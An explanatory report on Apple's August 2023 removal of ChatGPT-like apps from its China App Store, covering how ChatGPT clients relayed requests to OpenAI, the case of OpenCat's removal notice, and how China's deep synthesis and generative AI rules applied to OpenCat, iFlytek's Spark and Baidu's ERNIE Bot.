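# Apple's removal of ChatGPT-like apps from its China App Store, August 2023

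## Why did China have ChatGPT apps when ChatGPT was not offered there?

On 1 August 2023, two weeks before new Chinese rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its China App Store, which serves accounts in mainland China. Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* takes the count from Qimai, a Chinese firm that tracks app stores.

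OpenAI never offered its chatbot, ChatGPT, in China. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had a million users six days later, but signing up required a foreign phone number and a foreign IP address, which shows roughly where a connection comes from. A virtual private network (VPN) could supply the address by routing traffic through a server in another country. Deng reports in *WeChat kicks out ChatGPT apps after third-party services flourished on Tencent platform* that enough people in China got past both obstacles to start heated discussions on social media.

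The policy has not changed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, a help page current in 2026, includes Taiwan but neither mainland China nor Hong Kong. China also blocks access to the service. GreatFire, a group that monitors internet censorship in China, lists both ChatGPT's web address and the address that apps use to reach OpenAI's chat models as blocked in 2026.

### How a ChatGPT client works

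OpenAI had no phone app in ChatGPT's first months, but it had an API, a programming interface that lets other companies' software use its models. Outside developers had been able to use GPT-3, an earlier model, through the API since 2020. A ChatGPT client is an app that sends the user's text through such an interface to OpenAI's model and shows the reply.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer opens an OpenAI account and gets a key, a string of characters that identifies the paying account. When a user in mainland China types a question, the app sends it to the developer's server, which forwards it to OpenAI with the key and returns the answer to the app. The user needs neither a VPN nor a foreign phone number because OpenAI's systems communicate only with the developer's server. Feng reported in *ChatGPT ban* that by February 2023 dozens of accounts on WeChat, China's largest social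 network, were offering mainland users this kind of access.

The business was cheap to enter. OpenAI charged developers about six US cents for every 750 words of output, according to *"FleeceGPT" mobile apps target AI-curious to rake in cash*, Chandraiah and Gallagher's investigation for the security company Sophos. They also found that one app in Apple's store used such a relay, connecting to ChatGPT through the developer's own server. The app made money from advertisements and an $8 weekly subscription.

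Some of the removed apps mainly offered a better interface to people who already had access to ChatGPT. OpenCat, which Apple removed in August 2023, asked users for their own API key when they first opened it, according to Rocky (2023), in *OpenCat ChatGPT iPhone App is smoother than the web version*. A key required an OpenAI account, so a person in China who wanted one still had to find a foreign phone number. According to a later store listing, Early Moon's *OpenCat*, users can either bring their own key or buy a "cloud AI" service inside the app.

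Developers who served Chinese users also risked being cut off by OpenAI. In its current list of places where the API is available, OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that offer access elsewhere. But traffic from China got through for a long time. OpenAI waited until June 2024 to announce that it would block API calls from unsupported countries more strictly, starting on 9 July, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). Even then, seven developers around China told Jiang, in *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs*, that they were keeping their access through VPNs and resellers.

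### Clients, clones and Chinese chatbots

Press reports from 2023 often used the label "ChatGPT-like" for very different products. Some were clients, which gave users answers written by OpenAI's model. Others were clones, which used the ChatGPT name to attract users, whatever software they ran on. Several Chinese companies had also built chatbots on their own models, taking only the idea from OpenAI.

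ChatGPT clones spread quickly on WeChat in early February 2023. One, ChatGPT Online, gave users four free conversations, then charged 10 yuan (about $1.50) for another 20, or 1,000 yuan for a year of unlimited use, according to Wu's *ChatGPT knock-offs sweet talk China's questioners*. Wu writes that the replies did not come from the real ChatGPT, but also that some of the clones were "just portals" to it. Both can be true of different products, and paying customers had little way to tell which kind they were using. Chandraiah and Gallagher found a similar mix in Apple's and Google's stores outside China. Apps with names like "Chat GBT" imitated OpenAI's branding and charged for what OpenAI offered free on its website, though some did call OpenAI's API.

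Chinese companies' own chatbots are easier to identify because each comes from a known firm. Baidu, the search company, had ERNIE Bot. Alibaba announced on 11 April 2023 that it would build its Tongyi model into its services, one of a series of such launches described in *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I.* (Gordon, 2023). iFlytek, a voice recognition company, launched SparkDesk at the end of June. The August removals included both OpenCat and SparkDesk, while ERNIE Bot stayed in the store (TechNode, 2023), so the removals were not limited to apps using foreign models or to fakes.

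### Removals before August 2023

Tencent, which owns WeChat, removed such services before Apple did. Developers had filled WeChat with ChatGPT mini-programs, small apps that run inside it, and Tencent removed them in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. A search for "ChatGPT" among mini-programs then returned nothing, and users who opened one found a notice that its content fell outside the scope of the platform's service. Tencent gave Deng no further explanation. It left up the same developers' public accounts, a separate part of WeChat, and by February those accounts were the main way to reach ChatGPT services.

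On 22 February 2023 the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, the financial technology affiliate of Alibaba, not to offer access to ChatGPT on their platforms, directly or through third parties. Technology companies would also have to report to regulators before launching their own ChatGPT-like services. The Business Post's *China tells big tech cos not to offer ChatGPT services* (2023), which reproduces much of the Nikkei story, adds that Tencent had suspended several third-party services under regulatory pressure, regardless of whether they connected to ChatGPT or only imitated it.

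That account relies on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter and does not identify the regulators. Tencent and Ant did not respond to Nikkei's request for comment. The suspensions themselves are well documented. Feng checked WeChat that week and found four services disabled or cut back: Yibai Technology, ChatGPTRobot, Shenlan BL and AI Duihua. CNN's *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* (2023) reports that the operators of ChatGPTRobot and AIGC Chat Robot cited violations of "relevant laws and regulations" without naming any, two others cited business or policy changes, and the operator of Shenlan BL cited "various reasons". CNN called the cause unclear.

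Feng found that Shenlan BL and AI Duihua had asked their users to move to new accounts, which were still working on the Wednesday, so access had not been fully blocked. But the operator of a service that had stayed up told Feng that regulators had asked it not to speak to the media, so officials were evidently in touch with at least one operator. Together with Nikkei's report, this makes an informal instruction likely, though no written order appears in any of these accounts.

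An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei that the company would have kept ChatGPT off its platforms even without a ban. The company could not control the answers, the executive said, some users were bound to ask politically sensitive questions, and the platform would be held responsible for the results. Such a company has little reason to distinguish carefully between ChatGPT clients and clones. State media were also hostile to ChatGPT. Two days before Nikkei's story, China Daily had posted that it could help the US government spread disinformation.

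Using a Chinese model did not guarantee that a chatbot would stay online either. ChatYuan, from a firm in Hangzhou, launched on 3 February 2023 and lasted six days. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023) discusses the episode in the context of the country's censorship system.

There is little evidence that Apple acted against ChatGPT clones before August 2023. In January 2023, an app called "ChatGPT Chat GPT AI With GPT-3", which had no apparent link to OpenAI and charged $7.99 a week, reached second place among productivity apps in the US store. It had passed Apple's review several times in three weeks. It was gone by 10 January, according to an update to MacRumors' *Sketchy ChatGPT App Soars Up App Store Charts, Charges $7.99 Weekly Subscription* (2023), which gives no reason for the removal. Because this case involved a dubious subscription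 in the United States, it does not show that Apple was already removing clones from the China App Store.

### The regulators and Apple's earlier removals

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content and generative AI, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecommunications and internet businesses. By the summer of 2023, China had issued two sets of rules relevant to chatbots. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, had applied since 10 January (Tech Wire Asia, 2023). The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July, would apply from 15 August. In its notice to developers on 1 August, Apple referred to the rules already in force and to a licence from the MIIT.

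Apple had asked for an MIIT licence before. On 29 July 2017, VPN developers learned that Apple was removing their apps from the China App Store. Apple said that the MIIT had announced earlier that year that all developers offering VPNs must obtain a government licence, and that Apple had to remove some apps that did not meet the requirement (Morris, 2017, *Apple Has Pulled Anti-Censorship Apps from China's App Store*). The apps stayed on sale in every other market where their developers did business. ExpressVPN, one of the affected developers, reminded its Chinese customers that they could reach another country's store by listing a foreign billing address.

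The number of removals became public later that year, when Apple answered written questions from US senators Patrick Leahy and Ted Cruz. Apple said it had removed 674 VPN apps from the China App Store in 2017. It also said it had "questioned the legal basis of the request", according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2017).

It is disputed how much of this Apple did on official orders and how much on its own initiative. GreatFire's *About those 674 apps that Apple censored in China* (2017) asked Apple whether all 674 had been on the authorities' list or whether Apple had drawn up the list itself. *Censorship by Apple* (2022), GreatFire's later letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alleged that Apple removes such apps without waiting for officials to intervene. GreatFire's reading of Apple's motives calls for some caution because it makes tools for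 getting around Chinese censorship and Apple removed one of its apps in 2013. But its question is fair, and it also arises with the AI apps.

Apple's earlier removal of games was far larger. China has required approval for games since 2016, as Global Voices' *Censorship and isolation as China bans thousands of mobile apps* explains, and the country's Android stores had long enforced the rule before Apple began enforcing it strictly in 2020. Apple gave publishers until the end of June to submit a licence number for games with in-app purchases, then extended the deadline to 31 December. That day it removed more than 46,000 apps, including 39,000 games, in its largest single-day removal, according to Reuters' *Apple removes 39,000 game apps from China store to meet deadline* (2020). Apple left 74 of the 1,500 leading paid games in the store. These figures also came from Qimai. It was unclear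 why Apple had become stricter that year, according to a longer version of the story in the Inquirer.

In both cases, Apple could remove an app for lacking a licence, without finding anything objectionable in it. Whole categories could therefore disappear in a day, including harmless products. The games publishers did have months of warning.

Missing licences are also the reason for most of the takedowns that Chinese authorities request from Apple. Apple's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2021 attributes most removals in mainland China to apps operating without a licence. In 2022 mainland China made 1,435 of the 1,474 government takedown demands that Apple received worldwide, mostly over unlicensed games, according to Neowin. heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report* lists 1,285 removals in 2023, the year of the ChatGPT removals, of which 1,067 were games and 218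 were other apps. It lists 1,307 removals in 2024, of which 1,131 were unlicensed games.

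## What did Apple remove on 1 August 2023, and who ordered it?

Apple began removing the AI apps early in the morning of Tuesday 1 August, China time, according to Pandaily's *Multiple AIGC Applications Have Been Removed from the Apple Store in China* (2023), published the same day. The removals went on for hours. ChatGAi Plus, an app for chat, translation and writing, ranked ninth among the store's paid apps until that afternoon, according to the Qimai records that Shen cites. iFlytek's Spark, one of the removed apps, was back by Wednesday morning.

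*生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a note on China's filing rules for AI services by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (解 and 赵, 2023), gives the date as 31 July. It refers to a leading app store operator without naming Apple, but it quotes the same notice to developers. Both dates can be right, since the early morning of 1 August in China was still 31 July at Apple's headquarters in California.

### The count

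Qimai's data is the only known basis for the figure of more than a hundred apps. TechNode, which also used that data, wrote "more than one hundred" in one sentence and "dozens" in another. Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store* gives the number as more than 100 in its text. 解 and 赵 put it at nearly 100. These differences seem to be loose wording, because nobody reports making a second count.

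None of these accounts includes a list of the apps or Qimai's criteria for calling them ChatGPT-like. An analytics firm can see when an app left the store but not why, so the total may include a few apps that their developers withdrew. About a hundred is a reasonable figure to use. It is unknown how many of these were ChatGPT clients, how many were clones and how many ran on Chinese models.

Shen, TechNode and Gizmodo together name only four of the removed apps: OpenCat, ChatGAi Plus, Spark and ChatbotAI. Gizmodo gives no details about ChatbotAI. *Apple Pulls 100+ Generative AI Apps from Chinese App Store* (2023), from the news site Voicebot, reports that some of the others came from independent developers working alone.

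### The named apps

OpenCat, a ChatGPT client whose users supplied their own OpenAI keys, disappeared early on Tuesday. TechNode reports that it had a rating of 4.8 when it disappeared. One of its developers, Zhenlu Zuo, posted a screenshot of Apple's notice on X, formerly Twitter, and the press learned much of what it knew about Apple's reasons from that post.

ChatGAi Plus is harder to classify because the reports do not identify the model behind it. It was on the paid chart, so Apple was removing successful apps as well as obscure ones.

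Spark, which TechNode calls SparkDesk, ran on iFlytek's own model and had been available for about a month. TechNode reports that it returned after 12 hours, while Shen says it reappeared on Wednesday morning. If Apple removed it early on Tuesday, as Pandaily reports, those accounts differ slightly, but Spark was gone for about a day at most.

iFlytek's explanation, which it gave on a platform for investors, was that the app had gone through an update. That explains little. Apple normally leaves the existing version of an app on sale while it reviews a new one, and iFlytek is not reported to have said what it changed or who had asked for the change. Nor had iFlytek yet announced official approval for Spark. It did so only on 5 September, when it opened the service to the general public, according to Ma (2023), in *iFlytek's AI large language model service open to public*. Spark therefore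 spent nearly five weeks back in the store before that announcement.

Baidu's ERNIE Bot stayed in the store throughout. Anyone could download the app, but only people with an invitation code could use the chatbot. That restriction may have protected the app from removal, since Baidu was not yet offering the service to everyone. TechNode reports the restriction and the app's continued availability but does not connect them, and it quotes neither Apple nor Baidu on the point.

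### Apple's notice to OpenCat

Several outlets quoted parts of Apple's notice, and together the quotations cover most of it. Dao Insights' *AI apps taken down from China's App Store* quotes the opening, in which Apple told developers that it was acting "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government" and that the app would become unavailable in the China App Store. In the quoted text, Apple gives no agency, date or document number for the orders. Apple wrote of the removal in the future tense, but the apps were gone the same day. No report mentions an earlier warning, whereas games publishers had months of warning in 2020.

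Apple said it removed OpenCat because the app included "content that is illegal in China". Apple did not cite any answer, topic or image, and the rest of its notice is about permits. Gizmodo nonetheless took the phrase to mean roughly that the app displayed forbidden text, and connected the removals to China's restrictions on "subversive" speech.

Apple also uses the phrase for very different apps. *Isolation By Design*, a study of the China App Store by AppleCensorship, a project that monitors where Apple makes apps available, reproduces a notice to a VPN developer with the same words in the same place. Apple's only complaint in that notice was that the developer had no valid licence from the MIIT. So when Apple says an app contains illegal content, it can apparently mean only that a permit is missing.

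Apple then wrote that the government had been tightening its rules on deep synthesis and on generative AI services, "including ChatGPT", and that deep synthesis technology needed permits to operate in China, "including securing a license" from the MIIT. The VPN notice has a nearly identical passage about VPNs. Apple did not tell OpenCat which of the ministry's licences it meant, and the second "including" implies that other permits were needed too.

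Apple then applied this to OpenCat, writing that "based on our review" the app was "associated with ChatGPT", which lacked the "requisite permits to operate in China". In this English text, which Gizmodo quotes, ChatGPT lacks the permits, but in the Chinese text that 解 and 赵 quote, the app is associated with ChatGPT and has not itself obtained the necessary licences. TechNode's summary also describes OpenCat as lacking a licence.

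If the app lacked the licence, its developer could try to apply for one, but if ChatGPT lacked it, an application by OpenCat would not help as long as the app depended on OpenAI, which had no evident reason to seek a Chinese permit. Dao Insights reported that apps associated with ChatGPT would not be eligible for a licence at all, which goes further than the quoted wording.

"Associated with" is also a broad test. Apple did not distinguish between OpenCat, whose users were already OpenAI's customers, and apps that resold access.

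Apple closed by saying that the removal would not affect the app's availability in other countries' stores, and that a developer who wanted to return to the Chinese store should "seek professional advice" on complying with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, as quoted in *Apple Pulls 100+ Generative AI Apps from Chinese App Store*. None of the quoted passages mentions the upcoming Interim Measures by name, though most of the press coverage presented them as the reason for the removals.

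None of this explains why Apple removed Spark, which was built on iFlytek's own model and was not associated with ChatGPT in any ordinary sense. No outlet quotes a notice addressed to iFlytek. Apple may have given the company another reason, or sent it the same text by mistake.

### The data-collection explanation

China Star Market, a Chinese news outlet, reported a different reason. It quoted a source close to the regulators who said that the apps' collection and use of data were not standardised enough, and that their return would probably "take a long time". TechNode repeated this with the attribution. Pandaily stated much the same thing as fact without citing a source, so its report does not count as a second confirmation.

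Data handling may have been one of the officials' concerns, but the evidence here is too weak to treat it as the reason for the removals. The claim is plausible, because a ChatGPT client sends whatever its users type to a company abroad, and a Chinese regulator could well object to that. But it comes from one unnamed person, whom the outlet described as close to the regulators, and Apple's notice, as quoted, does not mention data collection. The prediction also failed for Spark, the best-known Chinese app in the group, which was back within about a day.

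### Who decided?

Apple has often been more specific about who wanted an app removed. Earlier in 2023 it took down Damus, an app for reading and posting on the decentralised social network Nostr. Haslam quotes Apple's email to Damus's developer, William Casarin, in *Apple yanks Twitter-like app from the App Store citing Chinese demands*. Apple wrote that it was acting "per demand from the CAC" and that, "according to the CAC", the app violated the rules on security assessments for services able to influence public opinion. Like OpenCat, Damus was a client that showed material its developer did not host.

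Casarin therefore knew which agency had objected and under which regulation, while OpenCat's developers knew only the regulation. They would not have known which agency to contact if they had appealed and Apple had referred them to the authorities, as it has done with other developers. After Apple removed the news app Quartz in 2019 at the CAC's request, it answered Quartz's appeal by suggesting that the publisher resolve the matter with the CAC directly, AppleCensorship reports.

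Apple continued to name agencies in later cases. When it removed WhatsApp and Threads in April 2024, it said publicly that the CAC had ordered the removal over national security concerns (Fortune, 2024; Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). In 2026 Apple warned a developer, in its *Communication Message*, that the MIIT had found a violation of the rules on personal information in apps and would demand the app's removal if the developer did not comply by 20 April.

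The missing licence cited in OpenCat's notice was the MIIT's, but the CAC could have ordered the removal. When Apple removed VPN apps in 2017, the missing licence was also the MIIT's, yet Apple told the two US senators that the CAC had justified the removal request under Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law, according to AppleCensorship.

Apple's two 2023 notices also differ on who found the violation. Apple attributed the finding to the CAC in the Damus notice. In the OpenCat notice, it cited government orders but said its own review had found the link to ChatGPT. The most likely explanation is that officials told Apple to act against a category of apps and Apple's staff worked out which apps belonged to it.

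AppleCensorship reports that court records from a former app reviewer's lawsuit describe an internal "China blacklist" and software that can automatically tag apps mentioning sensitive keywords. It also says Apple can remove an app that is not a VPN merely for being associated with VPNs. A broad search for ChatGPT-like products could have caught Spark in the same way, and Apple could then have restored it once iFlytek complained.

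That is still an inference. Officials could also have given Apple a list that included Spark and changed their minds the next day. Apple is less likely to have acted without any instruction, since that would mean it gave its developers a false reason in writing.

No published order is known. The press reports cite none, and neither do 解 and 赵, who discuss the removals in a note for companies that needed to know the rules. Apple and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's requests for comment, and Apple is not known to have made a public statement about the AI apps like the one it made about WhatsApp.

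Apple's annual figures offer a partial check. For China in 2023, heise online lists 218 apps other than games. If Apple counted the AI apps among them, they made up roughly half. The *Transparency Report* explains that since 2022 Apple has also broken down removal demands by government entity and by the law cited. A large group of removals under the Deep Synthesis Provisions in the 2023 breakdown would be good evidence of which agency made the demand.

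## Which rules applied two weeks before the new measures took effect?

On 1 August 2023, the Deep Synthesis Provisions were already in force, but the Interim Measures were not. Only the Provisions require app stores to check AI apps and remove those that break the law, so Apple's legal duty to act did not depend on the new measures.

### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

The CAC, the MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security adopted the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes "deep synthesis" as a neutral term that the regulators used instead of the politically charged "deepfakes". But the term covers much more than deepfakes. Article 23 of the Provisions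 applies it to technology that uses generative algorithms to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and includes "question-and-answer dialogues" among its examples. The Provisions therefore covered chatbots from the start, regardless of who had built their models.

Article 23 also separates service providers, which offer a deep synthesis service, from technical supporters, which supply the technology behind it. *China's New AI Regulations* (2023), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives OpenAI and Baidu as examples of technical supporters. On that reading, the developer of a ChatGPT client was a service provider and OpenAI was its technical supporter.

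Most of the duties fall on the service provider, which must verify users' real identities (Article 9), review what users type and what the system produces (Article 10), and label chatbot text that could mislead the public (Article 17). A lone developer whose app forwarded questions to OpenAI would have needed their own filter for the answers.

Articles 19 and 20 add algorithm filing and security assessment. For filing, Article 19 refers providers to China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, according to the translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Under those rules, a provider has ten working days from launch to give the CAC its name, the form and field of its service, the type of algorithm and a report assessing the algorithm's safety. The CAC then has 30 working days to process the filing. In practice, it usually takes two to three months, according to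 解 and 赵, because companies often have to supply more documents. Technical supporters must also file.

A security assessment covers how the provider runs the service. The provider can do it alone or hire a specialist firm. According to Latham & Watkins, the report must cover several topics, including who is responsible for security, how the provider verifies users and keeps logs, and how it deals with illegal content and complaints. The provider submits the report to the local cyberspace office and the police before launch.

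Both procedures apply only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that none of the AI rules defines. A 2018 regulation on security assessments gives examples such as forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and mini-programs, and adds any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions. A private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously resemble any of these, but lawyers read the phrase broadly. 解 and 赵 write that being open to unspecified users can be enough for a service to qualify, and Latham & Watkins think the phrase could cover almost all internet information services.

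### Apple's duty under Article 13

Article 13 requires app stores to review apps before listing them and to manage them afterwards. For deep synthesis apps, a store must check the security assessment and the filing. If an app violates state rules, the store must promptly take suitable measures, such as refusing to list the app, issuing a warning, suspending the service or removing the app.

Latham & Watkins describes this as a procedural check because the store does not have to judge the chatbot's answers. The firm also points out that no third party checks websites in this way, although website operators have the same filing and assessment duties.

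Apple had been under this duty since 10 January. The Interim Measures contain no article on app stores, so Apple's own obligations were not due to change on 15 August. Officials may still have wanted the apps removed before the new rules took effect, but that would explain only the timing of the removal, not its legal basis.

On 20 June the CAC published its first list of deep synthesis filings, which included 41 algorithms. Before then, an app store could ask a developer for a filing number but had no public list of these filings to check it against.

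The list was a poor test of compliance, though. The next one came out only on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, and 解 and 赵 attribute the delay to a backlog of applications. A developer who filed in June could have followed the rules and still not appeared on the only list available on 1 August. The deadlines were also poorly aligned, because a provider may file up to ten working days after launch, but a store has to check for a filing before it lists the app. Latham & Watkins expected filing to become, in practice, a condition for launching any AI product.

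Article 13 does not explain why Apple skipped the warning, which was one of the options the article allowed. If officials ordered removal, as Apple's notice suggests, Apple may have had no choice. Latham & Watkins wrote on 16 August that it knew of no enforcement action under the Provisions. Apple's removals had been in the news for two weeks by then, so the firm either had missed them or did not count removals by a private store as enforcement.

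### The Interim Measures

The Chinese central government published the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 13 July 2023. Article 2 limits them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

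The Measures do not define "the public". 解 and 赵 warn that a test version may count as a public service once it has enough users. A product sold to businesses may also count if those businesses use it to serve the public, for example in customer support.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content such as incitement to subversion or separatism. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for what the service generates, as the producer of that content. According to Zou and Zhang, Chinese regulations had never before treated AI service providers as content producers. Article 14 adds that a provider who discovers illegal content must stop it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. The developer of a ChatGPT client would have been responsible for the answers of OpenAI's model, but could have done little to correct them beyond filtering.

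Under Article 7, providers must use data and base models "that have lawful sources". The article is about training, so it does not seem to ban apps that only forward questions to ChatGPT, since they do not train anything. It also does not define "lawful". Neither the Interim Measures nor the Deep Synthesis Provisions bans foreign models outright. Foreign companies could also get algorithms onto the CAC's lists, as HP did in 2024, according to Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*.

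Article 11 is a more direct problem for clients, because it forbids providers from illegally passing users' input to others. A client can't work without passing that input to OpenAI. Whether doing so is illegal depends on China's other data laws.

Under Article 20, if a service provided from abroad does not comply with Chinese rules, the CAC is to notify the relevant bodies, which can then take "technical measures" against it. That fits a service like ChatGPT itself, which China could block even though its operator was outside China's reach.

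Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide a service, including "through programmable interfaces". Read literally, the phrase about interfaces covers companies that offer an API, such as OpenAI. 解 and 赵 think a company can also become a provider by calling someone else's API or by wrapping an existing AI product in its own app, as ChatGPT clients did. Latham & Watkins found it unclear whether the company behind an app must file its own algorithm if the company behind the API has already filed.

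Article 17 of the new measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation. The Deep Synthesis Provisions already imposed both duties on chatbot providers. Article 17 does not mention the more demanding model filing that later grew out of it. Zou and Zhang note that officials have never explained how the two sets of rules relate. From 15 August, providers of public chatbots had to comply with both.

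### What the regulators relaxed after April

The CAC had published a stricter draft on 11 April 2023 and taken comments until 10 May. The Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) covered research and development as well as public services. It required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final text requires providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. Under the draft, providers had to ensure the quality of training data, but the final text only requires them to improve it. The draft also gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it did not repeat forbidden output. The final text keeps retraining as a remedy but sets no deadline.

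The regulators also dropped a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Providers could still face penalties under other laws, as a 2023 commentary on the legal news site Conventus Law points out.

Some of the concessions were smaller than they looked. The draft required a security assessment and a filing before any public launch. The final text requires them only for services able to influence public opinion, but the lawyers read that as including most services. The regulators also deleted a rule that users must give their real identities, but Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions still required providers to verify users' identities.

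Zou and Zhang attribute the changes to feedback from the consultation and to the government's wish to develop the industry. The changes did little for ChatGPT clients, which served the public directly, because the final text kept the draft's broad definition of a provider.

### Which MIIT licence did Apple mean?

The Deep Synthesis Provisions do not mention the MIIT licence that Apple's notice to OpenCat called for. They make the MIIT, as the telecommunications regulator, partly responsible for supervision, but companies file their algorithms with the CAC. A filing is not a licence, although the press often treated the two as the same. In mid-2023, for example, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese online search giant Baidu's Ernie Bot joins iFlytek's Spark* reported that the CAC had yet to issue a "licence" for any generative AI product.

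Article 23 of the Interim Measures requires providers to obtain any permits needed under other laws and to follow the rules on foreign investment, but it names no permit. According to the commentary on Conventus Law, there was no licence specifically for generative AI, and there were no known foreign investment rules specific to such services. The commentary lists permits that might apply, depending on the service: the ICP licence or filing, a police registration for websites, and licences for online culture, publishing and audiovisual programmes.

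Of these, the commercial ICP licence fits Apple's wording best. According to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's ICP License (B25)*, the MIIT's classification of telecommunications services puts mobile apps in category B25, which requires the licence. AppInChina sells services to foreign developers and has an interest in stressing the requirement. The licence is also linked to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which Apple cited. Article 1 of the Provisions names the Measures on the Administration of Internet Information Services as part of their legal basis, and AppInChina cites the same Measures for the penalties for operating commercially without an ICP licence.

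The conditions for the licence include minimum capital, staff with social insurance and limits on ownership. An independent developer would have struggled to meet them. But the licence is not specific to AI, so not having one cannot by itself explain why Apple singled out ChatGPT-like apps.

The basic ICP filing is a weaker candidate because it is a registration. The MIIT's notice extending the filing requirement to mobile apps is also dated 4 August, three days after the removals, according to Winston & Strawn's *Mobile Apps Seeking to Operate in China Must Conduct Filings* (2023).

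解 and 赵 quote Apple's notice without saying which licence it meant, but they describe another MIIT procedure that could be relevant, the ministry's own security assessment for new internet technologies and services. A 2017 draft regulation on these assessments apparently never took effect, but they were taking place under industry standards. 解 and 赵 write that AI providers might have to go through this assessment as well as the CAC and police procedures, though the exact requirements were unclear. However, Apple's notice refers to a licence, and this procedure is an assessment.

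Apple may also have had no particular document in mind. It could have adapted its VPN notice, where the MIIT licence really was the main requirement, and kept the reference to the ministry.

If Apple meant a specific document, it was most likely the commercial ICP licence, but this is an inference from the wording and the general rules. Neither Apple nor any of these lawyers identifies the licence. Even with a commercial ICP licence, OpenCat would still have needed an algorithm filing and a security assessment.

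### OpenCat, Spark and ERNIE Bot under the same rules

The CAC's June list distinguishes service providers from technical supporters, and iFlytek and Baidu had their models listed in different roles. *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms* (Zhang, 2023) reports that iFlytek's Spark model was listed under technical supporters, which mostly serve businesses, while its filing as a service provider was for voice recognition. Latham & Watkins note that Baidu filed a large language model as a service provider, and count only eight filings by technical supporters among the 41.

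| | OpenCat | Spark | ERNIE Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the Deep Synthesis Provisions? | Yes, as a chatbot app | Yes | Yes |
| Open to the public? | Yes, for users with an OpenAI key | Officially on trial | On trial, for approved users only |
| Whose model? | OpenAI's | iFlytek's own | Baidu's own |
| Known filing on 1 August | None reported | Model filed as technical supporter | A Baidu language model filed as service provider |
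| What happened? | Removed | Removed, back within about a day | Stayed in the store |

OpenCat's removal is the easiest to explain. The app offered the public a covered service without any reported filing, and it ran on a model whose owner did not serve China. Its developers could have argued that users with their own keys were OpenAI's customers and that the app was only an interface. That argument would probably fail under 解 and 赵's reading of the Interim Measures, in which a business that wraps another company's product is a provider. Filing would also have been difficult, since the developers would have had to assess the safety of an algorithm that OpenAI controlled.

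ERNIE Bot's position was stronger, but less secure than it may appear from the table. The large model on the CAC's list was called PLATO, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023), so it is unclear whether Baidu's filing covered ERNIE Bot. Limiting access to approved users was not a complete defence either, because a large enough trial can count as a public service. The waiting list had reached about 1.2 million before Baidu stopped publishing figures, according to The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps*, though that number does not show how many people had access.

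The difference in filings could explain why Apple removed Spark but not ERNIE Bot. A reviewer looking for consumer chatbots among the listed service providers would have found a language model from Baidu but not Spark. The difference could also explain Spark's quick return, if iFlytek pointed out that its model was listed under technical supporters. It was unclear whether an app needed its own filing when the model behind it already had one, so Apple or the regulators could have accepted the model's filing as sufficient.

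There is no direct evidence for this sequence. A new approval is unlikely to explain the return, since iFlytek did not say until 31 August that it had completed its filing under the Interim Measures (Ma, 2023, *iFlytek files in accordance with AI measures*).

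## What happened afterwards, and how has the episode been read?

Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, four weeks after the removals, and within 12 hours it was the top free app in the China App Store. It was among the first chatbots that regulators cleared for public release under the Interim Measures. Reports from 30 and 31 August differ on whether eight or eleven companies were in this first group, which seems to be mostly a matter of timing. Eight organisations, including Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime and the start-ups Zhipu and Baichuan, could open their services at once. The count of eleven also includes Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek, and iFlytek did not open Spark to the general public until 5 September. The CAC published no list at the time, so the companies and the press were the only sources.

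The MIIT was meanwhile extending the ICP filing, its basic registration for internet services, to mobile apps. Under its August notice, new apps needed a filing from September 2023, and apps already on sale had until the end of March 2024. On 29 September Apple told developers that it would ask for the filing when they submitted new apps to the China App Store. Reuters noted that Chinese app stores had adopted the policy years earlier. To file, a developer needs a company in China or a local publisher, which is a serious obstacle for a one-person business abroad. The rule applies to all apps, though, not specifically to those that use AI.

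### How the filing came to include tests

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice, regulators added a third procedure, generative AI service filing, in which they examine the model itself. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies from Guangzhou's city government, the provincial cyberspace office takes the application and forwards it to the CAC, which publishes a number for each service that passes.

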